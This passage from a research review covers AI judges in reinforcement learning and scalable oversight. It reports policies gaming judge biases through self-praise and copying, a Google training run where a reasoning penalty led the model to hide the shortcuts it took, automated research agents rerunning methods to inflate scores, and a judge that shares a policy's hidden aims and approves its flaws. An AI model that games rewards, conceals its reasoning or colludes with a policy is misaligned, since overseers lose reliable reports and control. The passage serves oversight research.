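where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy is trained on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately. They date the start of reward hacking to the step at which the gap between the reward and the clean score has widened and the feature has become common among the high-scoring answers.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either instruction-following tasks or HealthBench, using an AI judge with one of four planted preferences in each run: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The model never learned to exploit the preference for blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the one for a set format in the health tasks, possibly because such answers were too rare at the start of training.

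Hacking began at widely different steps. In the instruction-following runs, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. In the three health runs, it began at steps 68, 91 and 460. Wang and colleagues explain the order with an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. In the instruction-following runs it was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the health runs followed the same pattern. Features that accompany good answers become more common as the policy improves, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Six runs are a small sample, but the explanation is consistent with the effect of exposure, since both depend on how often the policy produces the feature early on.

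Once the policy had found a bonus, it usually exploited it quickly. The share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded the format. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so the format was probably harder to write.

The table shows what hacking cost. Each column is a test of the skill that the policy was supposed to be learning.

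| Training reward | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessings | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage and left both policies clearly worse than before training. The bonuses for words and blessings cancelled most of the benefit of training on health questions, but the score did not fall below its starting point, so a developer who looked only for a decline would have missed the problem.

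A general benchmark might not have revealed the self-praise either. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the policy trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the habits the policy had learned. In the health runs, however, the self-praising policy scored lower, at 8.5 against 10.6.

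Hacking probably begins more slowly in practice than in CHERRL, where the bonus is large and always the same. CHERRL's "clean" judge has no added bonus, but it is still an AI model with biases of its own.

### Errors that a policy absorbs

A judge's mistakes can harm a policy that never learns to trick the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. When the judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question only. When the judge was wrong about a whole category, the harm extended to new questions in that category. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy then abstained on 98% of new questions of that type. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate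 did not reveal the loss.

The policy, by contrast, learned very little of what the judge knew. A more knowledgeable judge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance got as much reward, measured by the answer key, without a judge. They rewarded the policy for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and this did not wipe out the category of capitals. Their result concerns recall of facts. A judge may teach more about skills such as writing or reasoning, which a policy can improve with practice.

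### Systems that learn to copy their sources

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and write an answer from the passages they find. Developers often judge them on faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence is supported by definition, so copying is the easiest way to raise the score. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on such a reward. The reward rose throughout training, while the copied share of the model's answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and their length fell from 74 words to 14.

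In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) found that a policy can learn to satisfy judges it has never trained against. The policies were trained on easily computed proxies for what faithfulness judges look for, such as word overlap between answer and source, and they too learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, they stated the right answer 21% of the time on average, down from 51% before training. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge that checks only whether the source supports the text would rate the copied passages as highly faithful.

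The judge's average score was also misleading because it left out answers that received no score. One widely used faithfulness measure gave no score to between 28% and 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions.

Copying destroyed accuracy when it replaced the answer, but a policy that stated its answer first and then pasted in text stayed accurate, though it was tedious to read. Some policies learned to repeat the question, which did not reduce accuracy either. Both studies suggest that faithfulness is worth rewarding only alongside a check that the policy has answered the question.

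### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Penalties can go wrong in the same way as rewards, because a policy can avoid a penalty by changing what the grader sees. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

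During training, open mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, but they can be compared as counts. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46, while those mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the change was an increase in unmentioned shortcuts, and a person reading the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better.

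In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy.

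### How well the remedies work

#### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair their judges by training them on examples of bad answers. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each one, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences sound like the start of a solution but contain no answer, so the researchers labelled them all as wrong. They then added these examples to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set.

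On the questions where GPT-4o had accepted 10% of empty responses, the retrained judges accepted almost none, although none of the test phrases had appeared in their training. On a second set of questions, the larger judge still accepted some empty responses about 5% of the time. Retraining did not make the judges too strict. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.90 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

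Much of this robustness came from ordinary training for the task, not from the bad examples. A judge trained on only the original 160,000 responses accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on the first set of questions, though up to 11.5% on the second. The added examples mainly helped on unfamiliar questions, and they target only one kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal a final check, might also fool a judge.

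REFORM, a method from 2025, searches for failures more broadly, without relying on a list of known flaws. It uses the reward model's own scores to steer a text generator towards answers that the reward model misjudges, then retrains the reward model on those answers. Like repairing rubrics with deliberately bad answers, this still requires a reliable way to tell that the answers are bad.

Simpler fixes have had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably stop it from accepting empty responses and sometimes made the problem worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, helped substantially. A judge that sees the question may try to solve it and grade its own solution instead of comparing the response with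 the reference answer.

#### Auditing before training

An audit like the one by Lyu and colleagues takes little compute, but deciding what to do with the results is difficult. They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number it generates in one training run, and tested the judge on each listed pattern.

Blocking the worst flaw worked poorly. The researchers repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but it had never been the main danger, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, starting only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs.

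Choosing a different judge worked much better. One of the seven judges has only half a billion parameters and is trained to compare answers with a reference. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to exploit it. Newer general-purpose models vary. Qwen3.8 27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, but Qwen3.6 35B, released the same year, accepted one meaningless response on 85%. A developer could easily miss such a narrow flaw without testing for it.

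An audit can cover only the patterns on its list. It also provides little evidence about patterns too rare to appear in a few thousand samples, which a longer run might still reach.

#### Changing what earns the reward

Sometimes the reward itself is badly defined, and a better judge would not fix it. Even a perfectly accurate faithfulness judge would reward copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* therefore credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the policy wrote it instead of copying it, and it adds something to the question. In the median setting, policies trained this way had a 38% lower error rate according to an independent judge and wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. But when two AI judges compared whole answers, they rated the new policies only about equal to the original model, and they did not prefer any of the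 policies trained on older rewards to the original model.

A badly chosen correction can make the problem worse. In one of Nagori's experiments, policies had a copy rate of 27% when the only correction was cleaning the data. Adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, raised the rate to 99%.

Another approach, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit a badly worded criterion on every answer. It would do little about a bias in the judge itself; in CHERRL, for example, self-praise would still receive a bonus whichever criteria were dropped. None of the experiments above tested rubric dropout, so the case for it is weaker than the case for retraining or audits.

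Better calibration may also help. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them are. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with such a judge and checking the rewards against the answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an ordinary judge built from the same model, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, but calibration may not be what prevented it here, because the ordinary judge also erred mostly by undervaluing correct answers.

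A judge that is safe in this sense can still be of little use for training. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that check medical claims against evidence. Whether a policy could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's outputs were distributed during training, not on its accuracy on held-out examples. GRPO learns by comparing the scores of different answers to the same prompt, so it learns little from a checker that gives nearly every answer the same score.

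#### Checks that the policy never trains on

Lyu et al. and Wang et al. could detect exploitation because they tracked a second score that did not affect the reward. Developers can do the same. If the reward keeps rising while the second score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge, and developers can stop the run or return to an earlier version.

The hidden check can be a program for mathematics, but for open-ended work it usually has to be another judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues train a policy against one judge and evaluate it with a panel of three leading models from different families. The comparison reveals cases where the training judge gives credit for a criterion that the panel considers unmet.

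Such a panel is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the training judge. Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors that they were about as informative as two independent judges, and the self-praising policy in CHERRL got a good score from an outside judge on Arena-Hard. A narrow test of the relevant skill revealed the problem that this general test missed. Human checks are slower, but people miss different things than AI judges do. Reading a few hundred answers sampled during a run would have immediately exposed one-line solutions or pasted abstracts.

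The hidden score used as a check also has to stay out of the reward. If developers add it to the reward as soon as it reveals a problem, the reward improves, but they can no longer rely on the score to detect the next exploit. Google's model changed its written reasoning only in the run where the penalty applied to that reasoning. Using the hidden score to pick the best of many runs has a milder version of the same effect, because it partly selects for flaws the score doesn't detect.

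## Whether AI judges can assess work that people cannot

Researchers caught the policies that exploited their judges because they had an answer key, or because anyone could see that the answers were worthless. Neither check is available for a long proof in a field that few people understand, or for a plan to control AI systems that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term scalable oversight for research on aligning models smarter than people. AI judges are one candidate solution, and the case for them has three premises:

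1. Checking work is easier than producing it, so a judge no more capable than the policy can still assess its answers.
2. The judge makes different mistakes from the policy, so it notices errors that the policy missed.
3. People can state what they want even when they cannot check whether they got it, so the judge can apply a human standard to work that no human could assess.

To assess work that people cannot, an AI judge must be capable enough, must not share the policy's mistakes, and must apply the right standard. Strength in one of these does not make up for failure in another.

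### Producing an answer and checking it

For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A program can check a formal proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find. Sometimes only one kind of verdict is easy to reach. A judge may find it much easier to reject bad code than to approve good code, because a single failed test shows that a program has a bug, but no single test shows that it has none.

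Language models do not get this advantage automatically. On JudgeBench's hard problems, GPT-4o was about as good at judging answers as at solving the problems. But a judge can be useful without being better than the policy. Suppose a policy answers 55% of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. Both are right 30.25% of the time, and exactly one is right 49.5% of the time. If the judge picks the right answer in 60% of the mixed pairs, the share of correct answers rises to

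0.3025 + 0.495 × 0.6 ≈ 0.60

If the judge only guesses, the share stays at 55%. The premise can therefore require less than it seems to, since the judge only has to beat chance on the answers the policy actually writes.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are a harder test, because they have no answer key and the results may take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a model does well on tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) but falls for new attacks after release. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs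 and revised their scores.

The experts agreed little. One researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68%. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from those judgments, keeping pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on the resulting 92 pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional estimate, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

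The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce. The 60% is weak evidence by itself, because a model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score close to 60%. Stronger evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

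Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though Baig and colleagues rank both among the most capable models on general tests of AI agents.

#### Why the models did badly

Part of the problem was that models overvalued proposals that answered the question well. They had the same rubric as the human raters, which said not to focus on this. Even so, when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the verdict. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. That would mean it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

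Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Giving the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some and hurt others. The models' explanations often relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

The human side of the test also has weaknesses. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* points out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had no discussion stage. The labels record what experts preferred, so a model that disagreed with them could have been right about which research would succeed. The benchmark cannot show when a model's judgment is better than the experts', which is what oversight beyond human ability would require.

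Still, the result reverses the usual premise that judging work is easier than producing it. A model wrote all these proposals, but almost no model could tell which ones experts would prefer. Judging a proposal is harder than writing a plausible one because it requires predicting what would happen if somebody did the work.

#### When experiments give the verdict

Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Sherburn measured how much computation each model needed to reach an expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human attempts, a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1, which would mean parity.

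TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, which may be where they are weakest. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research designs with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Together with TASTE, this suggests that a model can be excellent at designing experiments while still judging poorly which ones are worth doing.

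### Models that judge themselves

Suppose a policy is wrong 20% of the time. If its judge misses 20% of wrong answers and the judge's errors are independent of the policy's, 4% of all answers are both wrong and approved. If the judge shares all of the policy's errors, it approves every wrong answer, and the figure is 20%. The nine judges in Kohli's panel shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes, so 4% is optimistic even when the policy and judge are different models. A model that judges its own answers is closer to the 20% case, even without any preference for its own style.

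Models have nonetheless improved by judging their own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, score them and train on the resulting preferences. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its answers more than doubled in length.

Most of the model's improvement in judging came before the self-training loop began. The model had first learned from human-written answers and from examples of judging based on human rankings. Adding the judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training then raised it only to 81.7%.

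#### Self-training with a large set of labels

*GRAM-R²* applies self-training to the reward model. It first trains a helper model, on about 40,500 comparisons with written reasons, to justify the label on a given comparison. The helper then justifies the labels on another million comparisons, and the reward model trains on the results. The reward model starts labelling data itself only after this training, in three rounds of 500,000 unlabelled comparisons each.

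The helper writes several justifications and keeps those that fit the particular comparison best. For a justification z, a comparison s and its label l, the score is

−ln P(z | s, l) / ln P(z)

Higher scores are better. Suppose a specific justification has a log-probability of −40 when the helper sees the comparison and −100 when it doesn't, which gives it a score of −0.40. A generic justification with log-probabilities of −50 and −60 scores −0.83, so the specific one ranks higher.

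Specific reasons can still support a wrong verdict. The helper writes a justification for whatever label it receives, and during self-training that label may be the reward model's own mistake. To prevent this, the method takes a majority vote over several predictions and drops labels with low confidence, but errors made with high confidence still get through. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the full method beat an ordinary generative reward model by 6.9 points on RM-Bench, a gain that combines the effects of the labelled data, the justifications and the self-training.

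#### Self-training without labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without any outside labels. The judge compares the same two answers eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The average of these votes is added to the average of the labels the judge gave that pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight votes favour the first answer, they average −0.25. If the past labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25, so the new label favours the second answer even though most of the current votes went to the first. Training then rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

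The table shows average scores across five benchmarks for judges built on two sizes of Qwen3.

| Source of the training reward | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Labelled data | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority of current votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current votes and past labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current votes, past labels and critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat training on labelled data at both sizes, but only the full method used a critique bonus. Without the bonus, training on the judge's own labels worked slightly better than training on labelled data at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger one. This suggests that the two sets of labels were about equally useful.

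This training can improve a judge without new information about which answers are better because, like voting, it makes the judge's verdicts more consistent. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on each of 70 pairs and 30% of the time on each of another 30, for an average accuracy of 65%. If training makes it always give its usual verdict on each pair, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it is now wrong on all 30 pairs in the second group.

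This helps with ordinary judging but is a poor basis for overseeing work beyond human ability, where the dangerous errors are the ones a model makes consistently. Correcting those errors requires outside information, as when Moonshot kept training Kimi K2's judge on tasks that a program could check.

Shared errors could also be deliberate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a forum essay, treats scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, as a separate problem from ordinary mistakes in evaluation. A judge with the same hidden aims as the policy could notice every flaw in the policy's work and still approve it.

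### Stating a standard and applying it

People can often say what they want from work they cannot check. A hospital manager who cannot read code can still require that a program never mix up two patients' records. Written constitutions and rubrics depend on this ability, and they work best when the requirement is clear and only the checking is difficult.

TASTE shows two ways that judging with a rubric can fail. First, the researchers shared a rubric but did not always agree on what it implied. Baig and colleagues attribute 21% of the disagreements to how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Only 17% came from one person misreading the proposal. A more careful judge could avoid the misreadings, but people would still have to decide how much novelty is worth.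 Second, the models gave the original question too much weight, even though the rubric specified how to treat it.

#### Critics that leave the verdict to people

If people cannot rely on an AI judge to apply their standard, they can have it point out possible flaws and decide for themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People with a model's help found about 50% more flaws in summaries. However, the researchers found signs that models could detect flaws that they did not mention.

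OpenAI later trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. The critic learned from people's comparisons of different critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but made fewer false reports.

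A critic helps by making the person's task smaller. A reviewer may be unable to judge whether a long program is correct, but can easily check a critic's claim that it crashes when a list is empty. But the reviewer gets no help with flaws the critic leaves out, and a claim that only another expert could check is not much easier to assess than the original work.

Newer work suggests that an AI assistant helps people more by showing them evidence than by giving them its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking the facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Using the AI's confidence to decide whether to use its rating or a person's also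 worked better than relying on either alone.

Debate gives people two opposing critics. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two models argued for different answers and could quote the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They would have understood the stories if they had read them, so a verified quotation could settle many questions. But when people cannot follow an expert argument, a persuasive model may do harm, as it did when RLHF taught models to convince evaluators of wrong answers.

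### Replacing judgment with measurement

Some alignment research avoids the problem because its results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents assigned to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hidden instructions. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submit it to a separate evaluator.

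The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. One more benchmark stayed hidden from the agents.

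The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%.

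The comparison behind those figures favored the agents. They could see an idea's score and try again, while the researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so its score includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

The experiment does show that agents can manage without good judgment when trying an idea takes little effort. Giving them a human researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference to how well they did. An agent that cannot tell in advance which of 150 methods will work can run them all if something reliable scores the results, but nobody can do that with 150 proposals that would each take two people four months.

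Instruction following got worse under the winning method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed evaluation because the test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

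The process also still relied partly on AI judgment. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and scored the simulated conversations used as a further test. In a second study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, aiming to raise its scores in such conversations. The resulting model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A weaker model improved a stronger one, as scalable oversight requires, but the evidence of improvement comes from an AI judge. The main study has stronger evidence because people read samples of the public benchmarks and responses before including them.

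Research with measurable results might still help with research whose results nobody can measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do much of the work of testing and improving methods for evaluating AI, including scalable oversight. In an early example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

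Researchers can confirm that an oversight method works on tasks where they know the right answers, but they then have to trust it on tasks where they do not. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An automated researcher has no score to improve on these failures until somebody notices them.
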